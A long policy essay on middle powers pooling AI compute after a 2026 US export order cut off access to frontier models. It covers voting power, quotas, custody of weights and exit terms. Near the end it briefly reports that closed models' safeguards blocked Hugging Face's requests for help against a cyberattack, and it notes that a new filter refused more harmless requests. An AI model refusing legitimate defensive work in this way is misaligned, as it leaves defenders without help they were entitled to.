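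Allied governments were not exempt. The EU had reached an agreement in early June to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not secure British access afterwards. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

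On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic announced this while it was still discussing with the government when Anthropic's foreign partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

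By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the US government early access to important new models, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for government research.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). To change the decision beforehand, an allied government would therefore have had to know about it and persuade the Commerce Department directly.

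### How a pool could fail

No AI pool lost a joint contract in June, but if six governments had bought access to Fable 5 together, all six would have lost it that Friday. Acting together would not have helped them, because Anthropic wanted to serve them but could not lawfully do so.

Pooled compute would have been only a partial substitute. After the withdrawal, Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reported a proposal for the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a pool would still have had chips the day after the withdrawal, but it could have run only models that it already had or could download. That might have been enough for routine work, since the German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but those models were much further behind Mythos 5.

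Existing pools depend on foreign chip suppliers, as JUPITER does on Nvidia. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that Europe's newer AI cloud companies also rely on Nvidia for finance, and that many of the largest sell spare capacity to the American companies they intend to compete with. Public bodies and regulated industries don't buy enough computing time to keep the European companies' expensive machines busy.

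A chip embargo would at least take effect more slowly than the loss of a model. If a pool's chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have four-fifths of its chips one year after deliveries stop and two-fifths after three years. Its members would start falling behind the frontier immediately, but they would have time to negotiate or find another supplier, which Fable 5's foreign users did not have.

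American companies also sell products meant to reduce the fear of dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, and finds that they offer more domestic control over computing, data and local versions of models. They can also create new dependence. According to CIO Dive, the Stanford researchers found that switching from Nvidia's sovereignty products to Intel or AMD might be costly, and that OpenAI's products might give customers better access to frontier models without more control over the underlying systems.

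Offers like these could divide a pool. Suppose six states bargain together with a firm and each gets terms worth 5. Every departure weakens the group, so five states would get 4.2 each, four would get 3.3, and a single state only 0.8. The firm offers one member a private deal worth 5.1, and it leaves. The other five would now get only 4.2 each by staying together, so an offer of 4.3 is enough to win over the next. By the time all six have signed private deals, the firm has conceded terms worth about 18 in total instead of 30.

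Members could prevent this by binding themselves not to make separate deals. Giving up that freedom would increase their control. EU governments have given it up for tariffs, which only the EU can negotiate. In 2020 they also agreed to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. Germany nevertheless arranged for 30 million extra doses from BioNTech, a German company.

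Separate AI deals are common. In May 2026 the French company Thales and the Spanish company Telefónica signed similar agreements with Google's cloud business for Germany and Spain, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. No AI pool has yet tried to bargain as a bloc with a frontier firm, so the claim that such deals will break up a pool is still a prediction.

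There is better evidence for the risk that the frontier will move before a pool delivers. The Gigafactory timetable has slipped, and the EFAI laboratory has not started work. Epoch expects the leading developers' compute to grow faster than the world total, so a pool could keep a constant share of the world's compute and still fall further behind them.

There is less evidence that frontier firms will hire away most of a pool's staff. Higher private salaries make it plausible, and ITPro reports concern that talented developers are leaving countries with little computing infrastructure. But that concern is about countries without a pool, and a good shared machine might persuade some people to stay. Orders based on nationality could also encourage foreign staff to leave frontier firms. Anthropic's foreign employees were locked out of the company's best models for two weeks, which may have made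 some of them more interested in jobs in their home countries.

### What makes leverage work?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why states can use economic ties to coerce one another. International networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. It can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

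The June order fits the theory closely. Washington had a chokepoint because Anthropic is an American company with users all over the world, and the Commerce Department already had staff and legal procedures for controlling exports. Anthropic's later promises of early access and information about misuse strengthened something like the panopticon effect, because American officials should learn about new capabilities before other governments do.

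Hosting a hub does not always give a government control over it. SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages, has its headquarters in Belgium. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, when EU law required it to. In 2018 it suspended Iranian banks again after the United States reimposed sanctions. The EU opposed those sanctions, but American pressure prevailed because SWIFT and its member banks depended on access to the American financial system.

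China provided a clearer example of successful counter-pressure in 2025. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic components, and in October it announced much wider export controls on them. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China controlled a supply that the United States could not quickly replace, and it could act without other governments' agreement.

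#### Access to members' markets

The EU's strongest legal power over frontier firms is setting the conditions for selling to some 450 million people. Under the AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which no small member state could credibly threaten on its own.

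Some evidence suggests that firms adapt when a regulator threatens their access to a market. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new age checks. But firms can also withhold products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for handling images and text in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable.

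Joint regulation can therefore give members more influence over how a model enters their markets, though it puts their access at some risk. It would have helped little in June, when the American government was the obstacle. If the EU had fined Anthropic for withdrawing Fable 5, the company would have had to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would use market access in another way, by setting four levels of sovereignty requirements that would in effect exclude non-EU providers from sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. European providers could gain customers and experience, although they would still need American chips. A threat to exclude American companies altogether would be less believable. Raconteur reports that most European businesses are putting performance and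 rapid adoption ahead of sovereignty, so they would complain to their governments almost at once.

#### Buying together

Joint purchasing addresses a commercial problem, which is that a small state buying alone would have to accept the standard terms. Six governments with one large contract can ask for lower prices, domestic hosting or longer notice before a service ends. Their bargaining power comes from their promise not to make separate deals.

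A contract is less useful against scarcity or a government order. The EU bought vaccines as a bloc of 27 countries, yet AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses it had promised for the first quarter of 2021. The EU sued, but the doses did not arrive any sooner. A joint AI contract could provide compensation after a cut-off, but that would be little help to a cybersecurity agency that lost access during an attack.

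European researchers disagree about how much to rely on such bargains. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some called for massive joint investment in European AI after the June order, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The two camps partly disagree about what is likely to cause a future cut-off. Contracts help if a firm raises prices or changes its products, but if the firm's home state intervenes, only a credible threat or a working alternative helps.

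#### ASML and other chokepoints

Middle powers control things that American AI companies need. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips require, and Japan supplies much of the other equipment in chip factories. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes a coalition that would bargain jointly with these advantages. Dada accepts that each is fragile alone, because new technology could make it less important and the United States could outmatch any one country. Together they might secure guaranteed access to frontier models.

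ASML is a potential chokepoint because it is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse it export licences. But the United States also has authority over some of what goes into these machines, including the light sources, which come from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The chokepoint's best-known use has also supported American policy. The Dutch have refused since 2019 to let ASML sell the machines to China, largely under American pressure.

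Using it against the United States would also take time to have an effect. ASML's main customers for these machines include TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, whose existing factories would keep working. If new machines normally raised the output of advanced chips by 20% a year, a three-month halt in deliveries would leave output about 5% lower than expected. Refusing to service machines already in use would hurt sooner, but it would also harm South Korea, a likely member of the coalition, and reduce the supply of chips for Europe's own supercomputers.

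A coalition also needs a way to decide. Since the end of 2023 the EU has had an anti-coercion instrument, which lets it restrict trade, investment and public contracts in response to economic pressure. A qualified majority of governments can decide that coercion has occurred, so a single member can't veto the response. But the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and Fable 5 was back after 19 days. The instrument is also limited to attempts to force a policy change on the EU, whereas the US government presented the June order as a security measure and demanded nothing from Europe.

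These chokepoints seem more useful for negotiating access in advance than for reversing a sudden cut-off. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI can work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. That gives them leverage while Washington is still seeking their cooperation. They could, for instance, agree to enforce common controls on chip equipment in return for exemptions for their public agencies and notice before any restriction.

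Dada also suggests welcoming American data centres to Europe in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. The data centres would bring compute and jobs, and the host governments could regulate the sites. But an American company would still operate the machines, so the United States could probably order it to stop serving a model from them. The guarantee would be much stronger if both the company and the American government signed it.

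### Would it help to include a home state?

A pool that includes the United States or China could make decisions that bind frontier firms. In the earlier example, where six states decide with four votes, a proposal that one member wants passes 94% of the time but cannot bind a foreign developer. If the developer's home state joins, keeps a veto, and supports 80% of proposals, the passage rate falls to 75%, but the pool's decisions can bind the developer.

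Adding the home state could be a large gain for rules on testing or reporting incidents. But the chance that it would support a rule against sudden cut-offs might be closer to 5% than 80%, in which case fewer than one such proposal in 20 would pass. Adding it would then help the members least on the issue that worried them in June.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes the most ambitious arrangement of this kind, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train frontier models at facilities with extensive security. The partners would start with a pilot, increase investment if it worked, and eventually bring in the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

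The proposal depends on bigger training runs continuing to produce better models. Belfield expects that by 2030 a leading run could need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few companies or states could pay for that alone. He recognises that the case would be much weaker if cheaper methods caught up or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

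Access to advanced chips would give governments a major incentive to take part. Belfield proposes backing the partnership with two other institutions: an international agency to certify national AI regulation, and an agreement that only states with certified regulation may import the best chips. This would make evasion harder, but it would also weaken the position of a small state that disliked the terms, because it could lose access to the chips it needed for its own projects if it stayed out. Its formal vote might not change, but it would have worse alternatives if it were outvoted.

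At the G7 summit in June, the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also asked governments to create a US-led coalition with binding safety rules, structured access to advanced models and chip controls that exclude adversaries, according to the German Marshall Fund. Under this proposal, the companies would accept more public authority over themselves but gain a protected position in allied markets.

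Membership in a looser American-led group offered no protection that month, because the order made no exception for members' citizens. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the United States had already set up Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals, and that the EU was preparing to join it when the order arrived. To protect allies better, Belfield's partnership would need to give them much firmer rights, such as their own copies of the model.

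China has taken a different approach. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founding members. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

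China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of extensive consultation. The organisation's declared aims are international cooperation and global governance, so it is closer to a forum or standards body than to Belfield's joint laboratory. It is also open to countries that would have little chance of joining a partnership of American allies.

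| | Belfield's partnership | China-convened organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in late 2026 | A proposal | A signed founding agreement |
| Likely members | The United States and its allies | China and at least 35 other signatories |
| Main work | Training frontier models together | Cooperation and governance |
| Firms whose home state takes part | American | Chinese |
| Main benefit for smaller members | Access to chips and joint models | A place in the discussions, and possibly technical help |

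China could use the organisation to make commitments about Chinese AI companies, which no coalition of middle powers can make for it. But any rule restricting those companies would need China's consent. Even if all the other signatories agreed that a Chinese developer must keep serving them during a dispute, only China could enforce that decision.

A home state has more reason to listen to partners whose help it needs. Intelsat's junior members gained influence partly because the United States could not build a worldwide network without them. In an American-led AI partnership, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have similar bargaining power because of their place in the chip supply chain. Togo and Tanzania have nothing comparable to withhold from China, though it wants broad international support for its approach to AI governance. Brazil may have the best position of the Shanghai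 signatories because Macron has also invited it to join his proposed pool. Two groups competing for the same member usually have to offer it more.

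## Which rules decide what members keep?

A country like Brazil, which two groups are competing to recruit, has most of its bargaining power before it signs. The terms it negotiates then largely determine what it keeps afterwards. Different terms protect its say in decisions, its access to pooled resources, its domestic skills and its fallback options, and nearly all of them require the other members to give something up.

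### Votes and the threshold for a decision

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence, which also depends on the threshold for passing a decision. The table shows a pool in which member A has 5 votes, B and C have 3 each, and D has 1. It lists every coalition that can pass a decision at a threshold of 7 or 8 votes. A member is decisive in a coalition if the coalition could not pass the decision without it.

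| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members at 7 | Decisive members at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 8 | A, C | A, C |
| B, C, D | 7 | B, C, D | Coalition fails |
| A, B, C | 11 | A | A |
| A, B, D | 9 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 9 | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | 12 | None | A |

The Banzhaf index is each member's share of all the decisive positions. At a threshold of 7 there are 12 such positions. A has 5/12 of them, B and C have 3/12 each, and D has 1/12, which happen to match their shares of the votes.

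Raising the threshold to 8, which looks like a small extra protection for minorities, gives A a veto because B, C and D can no longer pass anything without it. The index becomes 6/10 for A, 2/10 each for B and C, and 0 for D. D still pays its contribution, but its vote never changes the result.

When 9 votes are required, D has as much influence as B or C, with 2/10 each, because A and B together now fall one vote short. D loses its influence again at 10 and 11. At 12, every member has a veto, so the index is 1/4 for each.

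Luxembourg was in D's position in the early European Community. From 1958 to 1972 it had one vote in the Council of Ministers, while the three largest members had four each and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so if they fell short of 12 they had at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote could only bring the total to 11.

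A small state should therefore calculate the index before it agrees to a threshold. But the index treats every coalition as equally likely, even though D's only decisive position at 7 votes will seldom arise if B and C rarely agree. It also doesn't account for who writes the proposals.

The voting threshold can differ by subject. Members might decide the yearly budget by majority but keep a veto over military use of a joint model. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives each member one vote, but members normally can't vote on optional programmes they haven't joined.

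### Quotas and emergencies

Suppose the same four states share a machine with 12,000 AI chips and divide its time in proportion to their votes. D's share equals 1,000 chips. If the agreement expresses this as 8.76 million chip-hours a year, D could wait months in a queue and still receive everything the pool had promised. A right to use 1,000 chips immediately, ahead of other jobs, would give D much better access in an emergency, but a training run using the whole machine would have to pause or shrink.

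D might need 2,000 chips in a crisis. The agreement could let it borrow the extra 1,000 for up to 30 days and repay the hours later. The other three would lose about 9% of their computing time that month. Borrowing can't replace a quota, though, because it fails when every member has a crisis at once.

The members also need a rule for deciding what counts as an emergency. If the decision takes 8 votes, D has no influence over whether it gets help. D would do better with a right to declare an emergency itself. That right should cover only a limited number of days a year, so that no member has much to gain from false alarms.

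A joint testing body would need a different kind of quota. Each member could have the right to receive the full results within a few days, including the test questions and the model's answers, and to choose some of the tests. For a jointly built model that runs in the pool's data centres, the equivalent is a guaranteed number of requests per hour.

All these rights depend on the host state honouring them. States that buy a share of a EuroHPC machine already have quotas, but an engineer at the site can still cut off their access. Members that worry about this will want some of the machines on their own territory.

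### One site or several?

Putting all 12,000 chips at one site in A gives the pool the largest possible machine. It also gives A nearly all the engineers who know how to run it. If the pool put 3,000 chips in each country, every member would have a working machine and a trained team, but no single site could run a job that needed more than 3,000 closely connected chips. Methods for training across distant sites reduce this disadvantage, though Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep a slight performance advantage.

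The members could also put 8,000 chips in A and divide the other 4,000 among B, C and D. A training run that would take 60 days on the full machine would then take about 90. The extra month might not matter for a medical model, but it would be serious for a pool trying to keep up with frontier firms.

Secondment, in which a government lends its staff to the pool for a fixed period, spreads skills among members without splitting up the machine. If D keeps 12 engineers at the main site on staggered two-year postings, six finish each year. If four of those six go home, D gains 20 experienced people over five years, minus any who later leave for private firms. A guaranteed job at home would probably persuade more to return. The main site would lose six trained people a year from D alone and have to keep training replacements.

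The postings also need to include real work on training runs, and the engineers must be free to use what they learn. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents. They say a joint project would have to protect existing secrets and make rules for sharing new ones. Rules that are too strict will leave D's engineers unable to apply what they know when they return home, but a company like Mistral may refuse to contribute its best methods if the rules are too loose.

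### The European Space Agency's return rule

ESA tries to preserve skill by giving work to companies in the countries that pay for it. Under its rule of "geographical return", ESA calculates a coefficient for each member:

return coefficient = share of the value of contracts ÷ share of contributions

An ESA member that pays 10% of the contributions and receives 9% of the contracts has a geo-return coefficient of 0.9. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* explains that the calculation uses the weighted value of contracts. ESA bases the weights on technological interest, so advanced engineering can count for more than routine work. In practice, all members get a coefficient between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*.

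There is good evidence that European Space Agency (ESA) contracts help the companies that win them. In *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025), produced for the UK Space Agency, RAND Europe and Ipsos estimated that £1 million of ESA contracts raised a British recipient's research and development employment by 6.1% on average. The effects on employment peaked three to five years after a contract began, and the evidence for longer-lasting effects was more limited.

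But the contracts have not made Britain self-sufficient. Britain provided 11.2% of the funding ESA's members agreed in 2022, and its return coefficient was 0.99 by the end of 2024. Yet the UK Space Agency report found that the country still had limited capacity to build, test and assemble a complete mission, and called national programmes "vital". The employment figures measure the effect of the contracts, not of the return rule, since British companies might have won many of the same contracts in open competition.

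The geographical return rule may do more for ESA's budget than for members' skills. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry's trade association, argues that the rule secures public funding that would be hard to replace. The industry benefits from that money, but governments' contributions are consistent with the argument. Members agreed to contribute €22.1 billion in 2025, according to ESA's *CM25 press conference slides*, compared with €16.9 billion three years earlier. The increase is only weak evidence for the argument, because members were also giving ESA a clear mandate in defence and security.

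The main objection to the rule is that it doesn't always let ESA choose the best team. European Spaceflight reports that the rule can add complexity, raise costs and delay programmes, and that criticism grew as ESA's Ariane 6 rocket fell behind schedule. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing the rule. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that ESA's contract and return rules protect established national companies. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) describes industrial fragmentation as a constraint on Europe's space sector.

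ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024), from the European Space Policy Institute in Vienna, accepts that underperformance affects costs and schedules but defends the return rule, arguing that spreading work across countries makes supply chains more resilient. It also cites IRIS², a satellite network that the EU is buying under its own procurement rules. Only one consortium bid, and delays and higher prices followed. Abolishing the return rule would not by itself produce competition.

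If a return rule makes a project 20% more expensive, the pool benefits only if governments contribute over 20% more than they would have without the rule. This calculation leaves out the value of the skills members gain, which may be why they joined.

For its European Launcher Challenge, ESA is also trying to have governments adjust their contributions after contracts are awarded, to match the work their companies have won. Companies can form whatever teams they like, which should produce better teams but makes funding less certain. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some in the industry doubt governments will accept this arrangement.

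An AI pool could use a return rule for work that divides easily, such as preparing data, testing models and adapting them to national languages. The rule would work badly for the main training run, because one weak team could delay everyone. The pool should also copy ESA's weighting, because a contract to pour concrete for a data centre brings money into a country but won't teach anyone to train a model.

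### Who should hold the weights?

A copy of a joint model's weights gives a member a more secure fallback than a promise of access, but every copy also adds to the risk of theft, which the pool cannot undo. If each site independently has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, a pool with 15 sites has a 26% chance of at least one theft that year.

Copies of the model's weights also weaken joint control. If the members vote to ban a military use, a member with a copy can still use the model that way on its own computers, and the others might never find out. It could also remove the model's safeguards. Each member therefore becomes more independent but has less say over what the others do with the model.

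Escrow is a possible compromise. Each member stores an encrypted copy, and an outside trustee releases the key if the pool ends or shuts a member out. A thief who steals only the encrypted copy can't use it. But the trustee may have to rule on a bitter political dispute, and its host government could forbid it to release the key.

Members can avoid relying on one trustee by splitting the key among themselves, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose there are five members and any three should be able to recover the key. A computer makes the key s the starting value of a curve with two random coefficients, a and b:

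f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each member receives one point on the curve other than the starting point. Three points determine the whole curve and therefore s. Two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two members learn nothing. (In practice the computer works with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

This protects the other members from a host that locks them out, because any three of them can decrypt a stored copy. It doesn't protect a single member that the other four have excluded, because that member has only one of the three points needed. Once three members have recovered the key, nobody can ensure that they delete it.

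Some chips can keep a model encrypted except inside the processor, which might let a member run the model at home without being able to copy it. The member would still depend on the pool to authorise its chips and on the chipmaker, which would probably be American. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to defeat this kind of protection.

The pool could instead give members a copy of each model a year after its release, when a stolen copy would usually do less damage. Older models would be an adequate fallback for many public services, but probably not for cybersecurity.

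Data and code need separate rules. Most pooled data would be much less dangerous than the model if it leaked, so every member could have a copy from the start. Training code is more sensitive because it would help a competitor build the next model. But a member without the code would struggle to retrain the weights it had.

### The terms of leaving

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that most international organisations require members to wait six months to a year after announcing their withdrawal. That is a short time in which to replace shared compute, as Canada expects its national machine to take 18 months from the signing of a contract. At ESA, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so the notice period is one to two years. The departing state must still pay its share of commitments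 already approved, but keeps the rights it acquired as a member.

An AI pool could go further and let a departing member use the machines and models until its payments end. Its rules could also specify what happens to the member's stored weights and seconded staff. These details matter more than the right to leave, as Britain's regulators found when they regained their authority before they had enough experts.

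States that can be outvoted often ask for a guaranteed right to leave. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report that exit clauses appear in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those that give each state one vote and decide by majority, and 77% of those that weight votes. They conclude that vetoes and exit clauses partly substitute for each other. An exit clause also gives a weak state some bargaining power by making its threat to leave more believable. They find that such clauses don't make withdrawal more likely.

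### Do majority votes drive members away?

A pool with expensive machines needs steady contributions, so its founders should care whether members leave more often when others can outvote them. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, examined 493 organisations between 1945 and 2014. They counted 188 withdrawals in more than 160,000 observations, each covering one state's membership of one organisation in one year.

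The study classed an organisation as pooling authority if it made binding decisions by majority vote. It scored delegation from 0 to 6, depending on whether the secretariat was independent and whether the organisation monitored members, enforced rules or settled disputes. It used Firth logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event and corrects for a bias that arises when the event is rare. It also controlled for factors such as the organisation's size and the state's level of democracy.

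Pooling roughly doubled the odds of withdrawal, and delegation also raised them. Withdrawal was reportedly almost four times as likely at the highest delegation score as at the lowest, although the coefficient given implies about 2.7 times.

*The tyranny of the majority?*, another paper by Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler, used more detailed data on major organisations and reached a different result on delegation. It found that states were more likely to leave an organisation the more it pooled authority, and less likely to leave the more it delegated. The researchers suggest that majority votes leave some members with decisions they oppose, while independent bodies tend to promote decisions that suit most members.

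Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas disagree with both papers. They collected data on 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, tested the link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal in several ways, and found no systematic relationship. The evidence that pooling drives members away is therefore only suggestive, and the effect of delegation is even less certain.

Even if pooling doubles the odds of withdrawal, the risk stays fairly low. If each member of a ten-state pool has a 0.1% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within ten years is about 10%. Doubling the odds raises it to nearly 20%. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with fewer members, so a small AI pool could face a higher risk. They also found that pooling had almost no effect on withdrawal when a state's preferences were close to those of the other members, so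 a pool of like-minded states has less reason to avoid majority votes.

One departure could do more damage to an AI pool than to most organisations. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* argues that the average member is not critical to an organisation's survival. But suppose the four states in the voting example pay in proportion to their votes, and their training run needs at least 80% of the budget. If A leaves, 58% remains, and if B or C leaves, 75% remains. So A, B and C can each stop the run by leaving, even if the voting rules give them no veto, but D cannot.

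A threat to leave would be useful in negotiations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal as mainly a bargaining tool, and note that by some calculations states fail to carry out about 90% of their threats. A training run could still suffer if managers stopped ordering chips each time a large member threatened to leave.

Members could reduce this problem by paying for a whole training run in advance and keeping a reserve. They could also agree not to leave for a fixed period, as ESA's founders did for its first six years. Such a commitment would make funding steadier but weaken each member's fallback, since a state would have to keep paying for a pool that no longer served it. An exception for serious breaches, such as a host blocking a member's quota, would make the commitment less risky. The pool should also make rejoining easy, because about half of the states that withdraw from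 an organisation later return.

Delegation could also help, if *The tyranny of the majority?* is right. Members would vote on a few large questions and leave the daily allocation of chips to an independent staff, so they would outvote one another less often. But they would have less say over that staff, so the quotas would need to be in the founding agreement, where the staff could not change them.

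| Rule | What it mainly protects | What it costs the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold at which every member is sometimes decisive | Say | Some decisions fail or take longer |
| A veto on a few listed subjects | Say | One member can block an urgent decision |
| A quota of chips available immediately | Access | Interrupted training runs |
| A right to declare an emergency alone | Access | Some false alarms |
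| Secondment with a guaranteed job at home | Skill | Constant turnover at the main site |
| Contracts in proportion to contributions | Skill | Higher prices and slower work |
| Several sites | Skill and fallback | Slower large training runs |
| Weights for every member | Fallback | More risk of theft and less joint control |
| Encrypted copies with a split key | Fallback if the host locks the others out | Disputes over when to recover the key |
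| Long notice with continued access | Fallback | The pool must keep serving a departing member |

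## Would a state keep more capacity by another route?

A state can spend its AI budget in other ways whether or not a pool offers it acceptable terms. Joining makes sense only if spending the same money elsewhere would give the state less influence, access and skill, and fewer fallback options.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four routes. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML. It can align with the United States or China in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates has done. It can share resources and authority with other states, as EU members do. Or it can hedge, as Japan does, by using several foreign suppliers and building a few essential things at home.

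A state that specialises can have influence even without a vote in any pool, but it has to guess which component others will need in ten years and then keep the company that makes it. Chatham House cites DeepMind as a warning. Google bought the British laboratory in 2014 for more than $500 million, and people at the time saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI. Britain kept much of the skill, since DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, but the British government has little say over what the company builds or whom it serves.

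The UAE has secured excellent access to AI compute. It was the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus under an agreement with the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in return the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its fallback if it lost that access is weaker, because the chips are American. Few other states could make the same deal, because few have as much capital and energy to offer.

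Chatham House doesn't expect the EU to lead at the frontier. It thinks sharing mainly protects members, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate one member of a group. Japan has more freedom to choose. It relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies but invests in Japanese-language models for government services. This kind of hedging requires experts who can make systems from different suppliers work together.

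A state can combine these routes, but a superpower may object. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. The draft says members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft in August 2026, could not determine whether the department would send it. The immediate target seems to be China's new AI organisation, but the same wording could cover a pool of middle powers. Japan or South Korea might then have to choose between the alliance and the pool.

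### Does the blueprint judge its own proposal fairly?

Abecassis and colleagues compare their proposed partnership with three alternatives and conclude that only the partnership is acceptable. The table simplifies their ratings.

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly | No | Yes |
| Adopt open-weight models | No | Partly | Yes |
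| Back national champions | Partly | Partly | No |
| Multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They adapted the table from *Airbus for AI* and added the partnership. They rate the other strategies with their present faults, but rate the partnership as if it had succeeded. Importing gets a "no" for sovereignty because a supplier could cut off access. The partnership gets a "yes", although they concede in their notes that it would depend on American chips. It does deserve a better rating than importing, since an embargo on chips takes effect slowly, but "partly" would be fairer.

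They also mark down national champions such as Mistral in the table for being behind the frontier, but in the text they cite Mistral's success in coming close to the frontier on a smaller budget as evidence that a partnership could get there.

Even a share of infrastructure worth tens of billions of dollars would likely cost a state far more than downloading a free model.

A consistent rating would probably give the partnership "partly" in all three columns. It would still be the only strategy without a "no", which is an advantage. But a state can combine strategies. If it imports closed models for ordinary work and keeps an open-weight model in reserve, the combination also gets "partly" for the first two questions and "yes" for the third. These ratings are too coarse to settle the matter, but anyone arguing for the partnership has to show that its "partly" is worth much more than the combination's.

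### What can a state do with a downloaded model?

The UK AI Security Institute recognises several benefits of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can adapt the model and keep their data to themselves, and the developer can't change the model or switch it off.

This freedom can matter even when closed models remain available. When the AI platform Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

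Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running such models in government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They put the cost of adapting a model to a national language at less than $10 million. They present these figures only as orders of magnitude, but even the highest is a small fraction of the cost of a frontier project.

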